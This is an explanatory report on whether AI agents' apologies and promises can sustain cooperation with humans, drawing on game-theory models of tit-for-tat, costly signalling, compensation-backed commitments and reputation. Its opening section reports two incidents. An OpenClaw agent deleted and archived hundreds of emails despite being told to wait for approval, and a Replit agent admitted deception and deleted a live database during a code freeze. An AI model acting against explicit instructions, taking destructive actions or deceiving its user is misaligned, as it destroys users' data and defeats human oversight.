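# Whether AI agents that apologise and make commitments stabilise cooperation with humans

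## Social dilemmas, mistakes and signals that cost nothing

In cooperation, each party gives something up for the other's benefit. It breaks down easily because each could do better for a time by taking the benefit and giving nothing in return. People maintain cooperation partly by making promises beforehand, and by apologising and promising again after they let someone down. Economists, biologists and philosophers have long studied when such words should be believed, mostly using game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. The same question now arises for AI agents, which produce promises and apologies fluently, as does the question of whether their words help keep cooperation with humans stable.

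A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. An LLM agent is an LLM with access to tools, such as an email account, so that it can carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an agent named OpenClaw her real inbox after letting it sort a small test inbox for weeks. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails, and Yue had to run to her computer to stop it. When she asked whether it remembered the instruction, its reply began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," as quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec,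 deletes emails without permission*. The agent said it had written a hard rule into its memory to show the plan, get approval and then act, and it ended with "I'm sorry. It won't happen again."

The agent's weeks of good work are a reason for Yue to keep trusting it with her inbox, and so is the cause of the failure. An LLM can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw compresses the older parts of a long session into a summary, and according to The Daily Star, this summary left out Yue's rule. That looks like a mistake rather than a decision to cheat. But it also makes the apology harder to believe, because the agent claimed to remember breaking a rule that had dropped out of the text it was working from. The new entry in its memory is probably better evidence than the apology, if it survives the next compression.

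Jason Lemkin, a tech entrepreneur, had already had a bad experience with an AI agent's apology in July 2025, while building software with an agent from Replit. On the seventh day, Gizmodo reported, the agent admitted to being "lazy and deceptive" and apologised for doing what Lemkin had told it not to do. On the eighth, it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had frozen all changes. The agent later admitted that it had violated explicit instructions to wait for human approval, according to Fortune (2025). Two incidents don't show how often this happens, but they make the question practical. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Yue's emails were discussed on the main stage of an industry congress, where the researcher Kate Crawford asked how anyone can delegate to such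 systems with trust.

### The donation game and tit-for-tat

Game theorists study the bare form of the problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. The name comes from a story about two prisoners, each of whom can inform on the other or stay silent. The donation game is a simple version with two numbers. A player who cooperates pays a cost c, and the other player receives a benefit b, which is greater than c. A player who defects pays nothing. With b = 2 and c = 1, a player earns the following:

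| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player defects | 2 | 0 |

Against a cooperating partner, defection earns 2 and cooperation 1. Against a defecting partner, defection earns 0 and cooperation −1. So defection is better either way, and two players who both reason like this end with 0 each when they could have had 1. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player would gain by changing alone. (The fit with an AI agent is loose at one point. Yue's gains and losses are plain enough, but what OpenClaw gains by ignoring her is not.)

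*Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* explains that when the same two players meet repeatedly, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium too, because each has a good relationship to lose. The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It won political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament, although it was the simplest of the 14 genuine entries. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates earns 10, while one who always defects earns only 2, all of it in the first round. If the number of rounds is uncertain, cooperating with tit-for-tat earns more than defecting as long as the chance of a further round is above c/b, which is one half here.

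*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* points out that a tit-for-tat player has almost no way to signal its intentions except through its moves, a limit that matters for apologies.

### What one mistake costs

Real partners make mistakes when they misread an instruction or run into circumstances they did not foresee. Models represent these mistakes as noise, α, the probability that a player does the opposite of what it intended. Suppose Ann and Ben both play tit-for-tat, and Ann defects by mistake in round 2.

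| Round | Ann | Ben | Ann earns | Ben earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | defects (mistake) | cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | −1 | 2 |

In round 3 Ben copies Ann's defection while Ann copies Ben's earlier cooperation, and from then on they take turns punishing each other. Each now averages 0.5 a round instead of 1. Neither wants this, but they can't end the cycle while both keep to their strategies.

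Only another mistake ends the alternation, and it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation. With α at 1 per cent, one of the two makes a mistake about every 50 rounds, so each loses a payoff of about 25 during the first stretch of alternation. Making mistakes rarer helps little in the long run, because it lengthens each phase without changing the share of time spent in each. Over a very long game with rare errors, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection, so the average payoff is again 0.5. Two players who tossed coins would earn the same, a comparison that *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* also makes.

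Some strategies can repair cooperation without any communication. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, but a partner who spots the pattern can exploit it. Generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections at random. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, derived a rule for players who notice their own mistakes. Such a player stops copying its partner's last move and does the opposite, until cooperation returns or the partner has defected twice in a row while the player cooperated. Under this rule, after her slip in round 2, Ann would defect again in round 3 while Ben retaliates, and both would get 0. In round 4 Ann would in effect make amends by cooperating while Ben defects, so she loses 1 and Ben gains 2. Both would cooperate from round 5, and each would have earned 1 over the three disrupted rounds instead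 of 3.

An apology would be quicker if Ben believed it. Ann could say at once that round 2 was a slip, Ben could skip the retaliation, and both would be back at 1 a round in round 3. The apology could prevent the feud, in which each of them loses 0.5 a round.

### Free words and costly ones

Ben's difficulty is that a cheat would use the same words. In *Socio-Ecological Hypothesis of Reconciliation*, Komiya, Ozono and colleagues (2020) imagine an exploitative offender who says "I'm sorry. I won't do that again" only to win forgiveness and exploit the victim again. Such an apology is cheap talk, a message that costs nothing to send and binds no one. Cheap talk can still inform the receiver when sender and receiver want similar things, as the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in a founding model summarised by Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) in *Condition-dependent trade-offs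 maintain honest signalling*. In a single donation game, sender and receiver do not want similar things. Ann is better off by 2 if Ben cooperates, whatever Ann means to do next, and so has a reason to say whatever will make Ben cooperate.

Suppose half of the partners who have just defected did so by mistake and half did so deliberately. If all of them apologise, Ben learns nothing from an apology. Now suppose something deters four in five of the deliberate defectors from apologising, while everyone who defected by mistake still apologises. Five in six apologies are then honest, and Ben has good reason to continue.

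Making apologies costly can deter cheats. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (O'Connor, 2019) explains why the cost falls harder on them than on honest partners. Someone who slipped and wants the relationship back stands to gain all the cooperation still to come, say ten rounds worth 10 in total. A cheat who plans to defect again at once will gain only 2 before Ben stops cooperating. If an apology costs 3, the honest partner still comes out 7 ahead and the cheat loses 1. In this example, any cost between 2 and 10 makes apologising worthwhile only for the honest partner. Such an apology is a costly signal, a message that Ben can believe because sending it falsely would cost more than it gains. Paying the victim when apologising works this way, as does compensation that the parties agree on before play.

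A signal stays honest because of the difference between what a liar and an honest sender would gain from it, after subtracting what each loses by sending it. The honest sender may lose nothing. The biologist Amotz Zahavi's Handicap Principle, proposed in 1975, held roughly that honest signals must be burdensome to send, with the peacock's train as the standard example. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace how this idea became the leading explanation of honest signals despite being wrong.

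The 2022 experiment by Számadó and colleagues tested separately how honesty depends on the price of an honest signal and on the extra cost of bluffing. The 196 students in Budapest played either senders, who alone knew whether their quality was high or low, or receivers, who wanted to give a prize only to high-quality senders. The prize was worth 1,200 forints to any sender. In the decisive treatments, switching from the weak signal to the strong one cost a low-quality sender 1,500 forints and a high-quality sender 200, so a bluff lost 300 even when it succeeded and an honest strong signal gained 1,000. Separately, the experimenters varied whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the strong signal, paid nothing or received 100. The difference in switching costs between the two types of sender affected honesty far more than this price did, and with that difference in place, signals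 stayed highly honest even when honest senders received money for sending them. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) later proved the point mathematically for a broad class of signalling games.

This also explains why a bare "sorry" often works between people. Komiya and colleagues describe a model of apologies that require no sacrifice, which fits the behaviour of female rhesus macaques. The macaques make quiet calls before approaching a former opponent. They live in the same group for life, so a deceiver would forfeit all later dealings with the victim. When a liar stands to lose ten rounds and gain only 2, there is not much reason to lie, and an apology without sacrifice is enough. Where partners change, a cheat can move on, so the victim does better to ask for an apology that requires a sacrifice.

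An AI agent fits neither situation well. Its apology costs almost nothing to produce, and although the company that sells the agent has a stake in the user coming back, it is unclear whether the agent itself does.

### How evolutionary models test a strategy

So far Ann and Ben have reasoned about their interests. Evolutionary game theory doesn't assume such reasoning and asks which strategies would spread in a population where successful ones multiply. These models deal only with behaviour. O'Connor stresses that an organism's inner workings affect its evolutionary success only through what it does. So one can ask whether an apologising strategy survives without first settling whether the apologiser feels regret.

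Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, a study of agreements with compensation, use the payoffs above and a standard procedure. Each of 100 individuals has a fixed strategy and earns the average of its games with the others. From time to time one individual, A, compares its earnings $f_A$ with those of another, B, and copies B's strategy with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (f_B - f_A)}}$$

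The number β sets how strongly earnings guide imitation. At β = 0, earnings have no effect and an individual copies another half the time. At the study's value of 0.1, an individual copies someone who earns 1 more about 52.5 per cent of the time, a slight bias that adds up over many encounters. Very occasionally an individual switches to a random strategy instead. The new strategy usually dies out, but sometimes it takes over the whole population. A new strategy that earns exactly what everyone else earns takes over by chance with probability 1 in 100, and one that takes over more often than this has an advantage as an invader. The model calculates the share of time that the population spends with each strategy over a long run.

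Without noise, an unconditional cooperator in a tit-for-tat population earns the same as its neighbours, so unconditional cooperation can spread by random drift. Yi and colleagues note that defectors can then easily exploit the unconditional cooperators.

Risk dominance is a shortcut for comparing two strategies. Strategy A is risk-dominant over B if A earns more on average when the partner is equally likely to play either. In a large population, this also means that a lone A is more likely to take over a population of Bs than a lone B is to take over a population of As. In a single donation game, cooperation averages 0 (the mean of 1 and −1) and defection averages 1 (the mean of 2 and 0), so defection is risk-dominant. In a ten-round game without noise, tit-for-tat earns 10 against itself and −1 against a constant defector, an average of 4.5. The defector earns 2 against tit-for-tat and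 0 against another defector, an average of 1. Tit-for-tat is therefore risk-dominant, as it is in any such game of more than three rounds.

The same test shows how much damage free apologies can do. A forgiver cooperates and accepts every apology, while a faker defects in every round and apologises each time. Over ten rounds, two forgivers earn 10 each, but a forgiver who meets a faker loses 10 while the faker collects 20. The forgiver averages 0 and the faker 10. Unlimited forgiveness removes the benefit of repetition, leaving the payoffs of the single game multiplied by ten. O'Connor concludes that apology can support cooperation only if it is costly, hard to fake, or both. A forgiver who accepts just one apology passes this test, averaging 4 against the faker's 2, but must end a good partnership at the second honest mistake.

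## Commitments backed by compensation

The faker in the last example wins because it gives up no more for its tenth apology than for its first. Ann and Ben can avoid this problem by agreeing, before they play, on the compensation owed for a broken promise. Ann then needs to know how much Ben would lose by cheating and whether anyone would make him pay, but she no longer has to judge whether he is sincere.

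In their 2013 study, Han and colleagues added agreements backed by compensation to the donation game. The players meet only once and know nothing about each other's past. This rules out retaliation and reputation, so any cooperation has to come from the agreement.

### How one encounter works

1. Ann proposes that both of them cooperate, and offers to pay the arrangement cost ε that makes the deal binding. A lawyer's fee would be an example.
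2. Ben accepts or refuses. If he refuses, they do not play, both earn 0 and Ann keeps her ε.
3. If he accepts, Ann pays ε and they play the donation game, in which Ann cooperates.
4. If Ben defects, he pays Ann the compensation δ.

Ann is a proposer, and four other types compete with her. A cooperator always cooperates and accepts any deal, since it has nothing to lose. A defector always defects and refuses every deal. A fake committer accepts deals and then defects. A commitment free-rider cooperates if someone else arranges a deal and defects otherwise, so it keeps its agreements but never pays to arrange one.

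With b = 2, c = 1, ε = 0.25 and δ = 4, the player on the left earns the following against each partner:

| | Proposer | Cooperator | Defector | Fake committer | Free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Cooperator | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Defector | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake committer | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free-rider | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two proposers meet, only one of them pays for the arrangement, so each pays ε/2 on average and earns b − c − ε/2, or 0.875. A proposer who meets a free-rider pays the whole ε and earns 0.75, while the free-rider earns 1. A fake committer gains 2 from Ann's cooperation but then pays her 4 in compensation, ending with −2. Ann loses 1 by cooperating and 0.25 on the arrangement but receives the 4, so she ends with 2.75, more than she would earn with an honest partner. A compensation of 2 would make her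 indifferent between the two partners.

No player in this population proposes a deal and then defects. Ogbo, Elgarig and Han (2020) explain in *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* that such a player would pay the proposal cost ε and also owe compensation to every partner who kept the deal, so it would do worse than if it had never proposed.

### Where the two conditions come from

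Proposers must be risk-dominant against free-riders, fake committers and defectors. As before, they must earn more on average than each rival when the partner is equally likely to be a proposer or that rival.

Take free-riders. A proposer earns b − c − ε/2 against another proposer and b − c − ε against a free-rider. A free-rider earns b − c against a proposer and nothing against its own kind. Proposers are risk-dominant if

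$$(b - c - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}) + (b - c - \varepsilon) > (b - c) + 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \varepsilon < \tfrac{2}{3}(b - c).$$

Against a fake committer, a proposer earns −c + δ − ε, and the fake committer earns b − δ. Here the test becomes

$$(b - c - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}) + (-c + \delta - \varepsilon) > (b - \delta) + 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \delta > c + \tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon.$$

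Defectors refuse every deal and earn 0, so proposers earn more than they do as long as ε is below 2(b − c). The limit for free-riders already guarantees this.

With the standard numbers, ε must be below 0.667 and δ above 1.1875. The values used, 0.25 and 4, are well within these limits. In the comparison with free-riders, proposers average 0.81 and free-riders 0.5. In the comparison with fake committers, proposers average 1.81 and fake committers −1.

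An arrangement cost of 0.8 would reverse the result for free-riders, since proposers would then average only 0.4. Raising the compensation δ would not change this, because free-riders never break a deal and so never owe anything. Han and colleagues also found that raising δ beyond its own limit makes proposers hardly any more common.

People may not behave like the imitators in this model. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) point out in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* that copying whoever earns most makes sense only for someone who does not understand the game. Someone who did understand it would defect in a single prisoner's dilemma, but the agreement changes the payoffs. Once Ben has accepted, he earns 1 by cooperating and 2 − δ by defecting, so he cooperates if δ is above 1. Ann can work this out in advance, and she gains by proposing if ε is below 1. Calculating players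 therefore need roughly the same two conditions as imitators, a high enough δ and a low enough ε, with slightly looser limits.

### Why some free-riding remains

Even when both conditions hold, cooperators can displace proposers, because cooperators earn 1 among proposers, who earn slightly less after paying for the arrangements. Defectors, fake committers and free-riders can all then exploit the cooperators, and once one of these types has taken over, proposers can return. This cycle does limited damage because cooperators don't last. With the standard numbers and the imitation rule described earlier, a lone cooperator takes over a population of proposers about 2 per cent of the time, while a lone defector takes over a population of cooperators nearly 10 per cent of the time. In the simulations of Han and colleagues, the population consists of proposers most of the time.

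The method assumes that a new type either dies out or takes over before another appears, so it cannot show two types coexisting, as proposers and free-riders can. A rare free-rider among proposers earns 1 while the proposers earn 0.875, so free-riding spreads. But free-riders defect on one another and earn 0, so a rare proposer among them, who earns 0.75, also spreads.

Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017), in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, used a method that allows such mixtures. The formula they give for the share of proposers is

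$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon/2}{b - c - \varepsilon/2},$$

which comes to six in seven with the standard numbers. At that point both types average about 0.86. Two free-riders meet in only one encounter in 49, so mutual defection is rare, and the free-riding is a nuisance more than a threat.

In a second version of their model, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues made proposers spend ε before they knew whether the partner would accept, as people often do with time or money. A lone proposer among defectors then loses 0.25 in every encounter instead of breaking even, so a population of defectors is stable, which it was not in the first version.

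Free-riders can help proposers become established. Among defectors, free-riders earn 0 like everyone else, so their numbers can drift upwards by chance. Once more than a quarter of the population would accept a deal, a proposer gains more overall from these partners, at 0.75 each, than it loses on the others, at 0.25 each. The population can then settle at three proposers to one free-rider. In simulations without free-riders, pure defectors replaced this mixture.

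A proposer benefits from checking, with little effort, whether a partner will accept a deal before putting resources into it. It can save more resources by offering deals only when it is unsure what the partner intends, the strategy studied in *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas*.

### Sharing the arrangement cost

Han and colleagues also tried a more direct remedy for free-riding, in which the proposer asks the partner to pay half of ε and does not play with anyone who declines. A free-rider must then pay its half or go without the deal, and either way it does no better than the proposer.

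Splitting the arrangement cost relaxes both limits. The cost can be anything below 2(b − c), which is 2 in the standard game and three times the old limit. The compensation only has to exceed c + ε/4, or 1.0625, because a fake committer must also pay half the arrangement cost to enter the deal. Proposers who demand a share do slightly worse than those who cover the full cost, but only when that cost is almost zero, because the request then deters partners without saving much.

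### Punishing without an agreement

People can also make defection expensive without an agreement. A costly punisher cooperates with everyone and, when a partner defects, pays ε to reduce that partner's earnings by δ, but receives no compensation.

Punishment of this kind has to be far harsher to produce as much cooperation as agreements do. With ε at about 0.05, Han and colleagues found that it needs a δ of about 14. Much of the difference probably comes from how each strategy fares when it is rare. A lone punisher among defectors loses 1.05 in every encounter, because it both cooperates with the defector and punishes it. A lone proposer loses nothing, because defectors turn down its offer and no game takes place.

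Experiments also show that some punishers penalise people who have done nothing wrong, whereas under an agreement only those who accepted it can owe compensation. But when the cost of arranging an agreement (ε) is large, punishment produces more cooperation unless proposers share that cost. Free-riders outcompete proposers who bear it alone, while punishers penalise free-riders like any other defector.

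### When the compensation may not arrive

So far every cheat has paid up. In practice a fake committer who has just pocketed 2 will be reluctant to hand over 4. Han and colleagues handle this with an enforcement probability p, the chance that the compensation owed is in fact paid. A proposer can then expect pδ on average, and this product has to pass the limit that δ alone passed before:

$$p\,\delta > c + \tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon.$$

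With δ = 4, p has to be above 1.1875/4, or about 0.30. The last two columns of the table give each type's average in the risk-dominance test.

| p | Fake committer earns from a proposer | Proposer earns from a fake committer | Proposer's average | Fake committer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 2.75 | 1.81 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.05 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.45 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
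| 0 | 2 | −1.25 | −0.19 | 1 |

At p = 0.2, a fake committer pays 0.8 in compensation on average and keeps 1.2 of the 2 it gained. An honest partner would have earned 1, so cheating earns 0.2 more than honesty. The proposer loses 0.45 each time it meets a fake committer.

Cheating stops being better than honesty once p reaches 0.25, a little earlier than the table suggests, because the cheat then expects to pay at least the 1 it saved by defecting. Proposers need slightly stronger enforcement because they also have to recover what they spend on arrangements. Until p reaches 0.5, a cheat still earns more than a defector who refuses the deal, so weak enforcement gives dishonest players a reason to sign.

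A larger compensation can make up for a smaller p. At p = 0.2, a compensation of δ = 6 would be enough. But the cheat must be able to pay that much, and an AI agent's ability to pay depends on contracts that bind whoever is responsible for it.

When the compensation p is zero, a commitment is cheap talk for which the proposer has paid. Song and Han (2025) examined such non-binding agreements in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, using a game that players can leave. After deciding whether to sign, each player cooperates, defects or exits, and if either exits, both receive a safe payoff between 0 and 1. The option to leave made players slightly more willing to sign but did not increase cooperation, which fell almost to zero as soon as signing cost anything, and many players left. A high sign-up rate is therefore poor evidence that an agreement increases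 cooperation.

An outside institution can give players an incentive to keep their commitments. Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, notes that earlier models assumed compensation would be enforced. Han's model instead includes an institution that either rewards players who keep a commitment or fines those who break one. Both parties share the cost of the arrangement. Under either method, the institution must spend more than c = 1 per player for honest committers to be risk-dominant over fake ones.

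Beyond that point, rewards work over a wider range. With a budget of 2 per player, commitment survives an arrangement cost of up to 6 under rewards but only up to 2 under fines. Rewards give people a reason to sign, while fines affect only those who have signed. For the same reason, it often helps to spend part of the budget on rewarding people just for signing. But if too much is spent this way, little is left to reward those who keep their word, and players who sign and then defect take over. Han assumes that a reward and a fine of the same size cost the institution the same, which favours rewards because a successful reward scheme has to pay nearly everyone.

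The terms of the reward also matter. When Song and Han rewarded only players who signed and then cooperated, a reward of about 0.75 was enough to turn a mostly defecting population into a mostly cooperating one. When they rewarded anyone who signed and did not defect, some players signed, collected the reward and left. However, this looser rule could make the population better off overall when leaving was worth a lot and the budget was small.

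### Reputation in place of compensation

People keep many promises that no court would enforce, such as a promise to meet for coffee. Krellner and Han (2025), in *Words are not Wind*, asked whether reputation alone could get people to keep such promises. In their model, two randomly paired players each decide whether to commit. If both are willing, they announce a joint commitment, each incurs an arrangement cost, and they play. Everyone else observes, thinking well of a player who cooperates under a commitment and badly of one who defects under it, and ignoring actions taken without one.

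Each of the nine competing strategies combines a rule for committing (never, always, or only with partners of good reputation) with a rule for cooperating (never, always, or only under a commitment). The most successful strategy in the main simulations was to commit only with partners of good reputation and cooperate only under a commitment.

Suppose cooperating raises the partner's payoff by b = 2 and lowers the cooperator's by c = 1, the arrangement lowers each party's payoff by 0.25, and observers misread one action in a hundred. Two careful players then trust each other about 98 per cent of the time and earn 0.74 on average. A known cheat gets a commitment from a careful player only one time in a hundred, when that player has misread its last defection, and earns about 0.02. The cheat earns so little because it has lost nearly all its future partners, even though nobody has collected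 any compensation.

Krellner and Han found cooperation rates above 70 per cent in almost every case where b − c exceeded each player's arrangement cost. The numbers above meet that condition, but the results are not directly comparable with those of the 2013 model, because earnings guide imitation ten times as strongly in Krellner and Han's main simulations. Cooperation declined when they weakened that influence.

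Ignoring what happens outside commitments solves an old problem with reputation. Suppose Ann refuses to help Ben because she thinks he is a cheat. In many earlier models, an observer who thinks well of Ben will now think badly of Ann, and such disagreements can spread until nobody trusts anybody. Here Ann can decline the commitment and defect without harming her reputation. It also matters that the commitment is joint. If observers judged Ann whenever she alone had promised, Ben could escape judgement by never promising anything, and Ann would have little reason to promise either.

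Cheats still survive. Careful players sometimes turn away honest partners whose actions were misread, and so lose the benefit of cooperating. Players who trust everyone avoid that loss, so they spread, and cheats then exploit them until careful players become common again. The most successful cheats watch reputations themselves and deceive only partners who are likely to keep their side of the agreement. Cheating became more common when the benefit of cooperation was much larger than the cost of the arrangement. Krellner and Han suggest this might explain deliberately expensive ceremonies, such as lavish weddings, although players in their model could not choose how much to spend.

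Reputation can replace compensation, but only under demanding conditions. Krellner and Han assume that everyone observes every game and knows for certain whether the players had committed. They did not test what happens when people miss some games or mistake a private understanding for a commitment. They also assume that every player keeps one identity and starts with a good reputation. A cheat who could return under a new identity after each broken promise would earn 1.75 each time, compared with 0.75 for an honest player. Compensation works without a record of past behaviour, provided someone can collect it.

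### Commitments that do harm

In all these models, commitment is good because it leads to cooperation. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that commitment does not necessarily do so. They mean commitments that come from a person's character or emotions rather than a contract. Guilt can commit someone to repaying a favour, and anger can commit someone to revenge. Acting on such a feeling leaves the person worse off at the time, but having it can still benefit them because others who know about it behave differently.

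One of their examples is the trust game. Ann can keep 3 euros or send them to Ben. If she sends them, they double to 6 and Ben decides how much to return. If Ben is purely selfish, he would return nothing, so Ann keeps her 3 euros and Ben gets nothing. If Ann knows that Ben would feel too guilty to return less than 4, she sends the money, and she ends up with 4 euros and Ben with 2. Ben is therefore 2 euros better off than if he were purely selfish, even though guilt makes him return 4.

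Suppose Ann proposes how to divide 4 euros with Ben, and neither gets anything if he rejects her proposal. If Ben were selfish, he would accept 1 euro, but if he is known to reject anything less than 2, he gets 2. His commitment gains him a euro at Ann's expense without adding to the total. Akdeniz and van Veelen give the more extreme example of a mafia boss who destroys businesses that do not pay enough protection money. His readiness to carry out a costly threat makes victims pay more and leaves the group as a whole poorer. They write that a theory of commitment "predicts good as well as evil to be part of human nature".

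People can also fake commitments of this kind. Someone who only seems vengeful or loyal does even better than someone who really is, because they avoid the losses that come with acting that way. Akdeniz and van Veelen therefore expect an endless contest between the truly committed, those who fake it and those who try to tell them apart. People have some ability to tell them apart. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite an experiment in which participants who saw only photographs taken beforehand guessed better than chance who had rejected an unfair offer.

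The agreements of Han and colleagues avoid extortion because a player loses nothing by refusing. If Ben turns Ann down, both earn 0 and he can play with someone else, so he has no reason to accept a deal that would leave him worse off. This protection fails if the proposer can make refusal painful. It also doesn't cover anyone outside the deal. Two firms that promise each other to keep prices high are also cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, and a reliable penalty for breaking the promise would help them keep prices high at their customers' expense.

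## Apology, forgiveness and retaliation after a broken agreement

If Ann and Ben meet only once, neither has any reason to forgive the other. If they expect to go on dealing with each other, they can lose a lot by ending their agreement at the first broken promise, because sooner or later one of them will break a promise by mistake. The other must then choose whether to take the compensation and end the agreement, or accept less and carry on.

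### Early models of repair

Okamoto and Matsumura (2000), in *The evolution of punishment and apology*, added two signals to the repeated prisoner's dilemma: punishment and apology, both given immediately after a defection. Punishing reduced the payoffs of both the punisher and the punished, and apologising reduced the apologiser's payoff. A strategy that used both signals was evolutionarily stable under certain conditions, meaning that once everyone used it, no rare alternative could spread. In simulations, it could take over when the punisher lost little, when the punished player lost a lot, or when the apologiser lost a lot. The relative size of the apologiser's loss had the clearest effect.

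Okamoto and Matsumura had animals in mind as well as people. In a conference abstract on the same model, Okamoto mentions that rhesus macaques that find food and don't call receive more aggression from latecomers than those that do. Apologising can be risky for monkeys too, since a low-ranking monkey that approaches a former opponent may be attacked again.

Players can also make amends through their moves alone. The economist Robert Sugden proposed one such strategy, contrite tit-for-tat, in 1986. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund studied it in detail in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (1997). Each player has a good or a bad standing. A player loses its good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. A player in good standing keeps it when defecting against a partner in bad standing. Contrite tit-for-tat defects only when it is in good standing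 and its partner is not.

Suppose Ann and Ben both play this way and Ann defects by mistake in round 2. In round 3 she cooperates while Ben defects. She doesn't retaliate, so both cooperate from round 4. Each earns 1 over the two disrupted rounds instead of 2. The strategy is also hard to exploit, because against a constant defector it loses only in the first round. Boerlijst and colleagues ran 100 simulations that started with constant defectors and a high temptation to defect, and 79 ended with contrite tit-for-tat or a similar strategy.

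Contrition fails when the players disagree about what happened. If Ben wrongly believes that Ann defected, he retaliates and thinks he is justified. Ann sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates in turn, and they end up taking turns defecting, like two ordinary tit-for-tat players. The models of apology discussed below don't address this problem because they allow for mistakes in players' actions but assume that partners always see those actions correctly.

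Why should Ben believe in Ann's contrition? Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, cite the suggestion that accepting a round of retaliation is itself a signal, because someone with bad intentions would not put up with it. Their own model puts the earlier argument for costly apologies into a general condition:

$$b_e < a < b_c\,\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

Here a is the cost of the apology, $b_e$ is what an offender gains by exploiting the partner once, $b_c$ is what each gains from a round of cooperation, and w is the chance of another round. If $b_e$ is 2, $b_c$ is 1 and w is 90 per cent, the apology must cost between 2 and 9. In the model, a person's sincerity can vary between relationships, because they may value one and not another. Ben therefore learns from Ann's apology how much she values him as a partner.

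The economist Benjamin Ho argued that apologies that require no sacrifice can also be honest if people punish the deceptive ones. Ohtsubo and Watanabe doubt that this threat would work. A victim who accepts such an apology and threatens to punish a repeat offence has just chosen not to punish, so the offender may not take the threat seriously.

### A lasting agreement with mistakes

*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) adds apology to the model of agreements backed by compensation. It keeps the standard parameter values but lets the players meet repeatedly. After each round there is a 90 per cent chance of another, so a pair plays ten rounds on average.

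Before the first round, a player can propose that both cooperate in every round. The proposer pays ε once for the whole relationship. If one player defects, deliberately or through noise (α), that player owes δ and the agreement ends. Each strategy therefore also needs a rule for playing without an agreement, which can be to always cooperate, always defect, play tit-for-tat or play the reverse of tit-for-tat.

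Mistakes shorten these agreements. If each player has a 10 per cent chance of making a mistake in each round (α = 0.1), two players who intend to cooperate both do so in 81 per cent of rounds, and an agreement that would otherwise last ten rounds lasts about 3.7 on average. With α at 0.01, it lasts about 8.5.

### Without apologies, retaliation does best

The model first left out apologies. The most successful players proposed an agreement, cooperated while it lasted, and defected in every remaining round once it was broken. With α at 0.1, the population spent 38 per cent of the time with these retaliating proposers and 11 per cent with pure defectors, according to the full list of strategies in Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues' supplement. Proposers who switched to tit-for-tat after a break accounted for another 11 per cent.

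This is surprising, because tit-for-tat is the best strategy in this game when nobody can make agreements and mistakes are rare. One likely explanation is that tit-for-tat begins by cooperating with a partner who has just broken an agreement, and such a partner is more likely to be a cheat than one met at random. This is because two honest partners spend most of their time under the agreement, at least when mistakes are rare.

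Retaliating also worked better than leaving. In a version where play stopped whenever a partner refused or broke an agreement, proposers accounted for only 11 per cent of the time at the same noise level, and pure defectors for 20 per cent. Proposers who left did well when the noise level, α, was 0.001, so leaving is a reasonable response only where mistakes are very rare. When Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues let each strategy include its own choice between leaving and playing on, the best strategies nearly always played on and defected.

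Even with retaliation, populations with agreements cooperated more than those without, reaching a cooperation level of about 60 per cent in the version where play always continued. But at α = 0.1, two well-meaning proposers who retaliate earn about 3.8 each over the whole relationship, less than half of the nearly 9 they could have earned.

Forgiving without asking for anything in return recovers some of this loss only when cooperation is very valuable. In the supplement, forgivers did better than players who never forgave only when b was at least about three times c. At lower benefits, strategies that forgave more often did worse. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports a similar limit for players who take turns. Noise made forgiveness essential there, but exploiters could take advantage of it when cooperation was not valuable enough, and it also failed in populations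 that exploiters already dominated.

### How much an apology must cost

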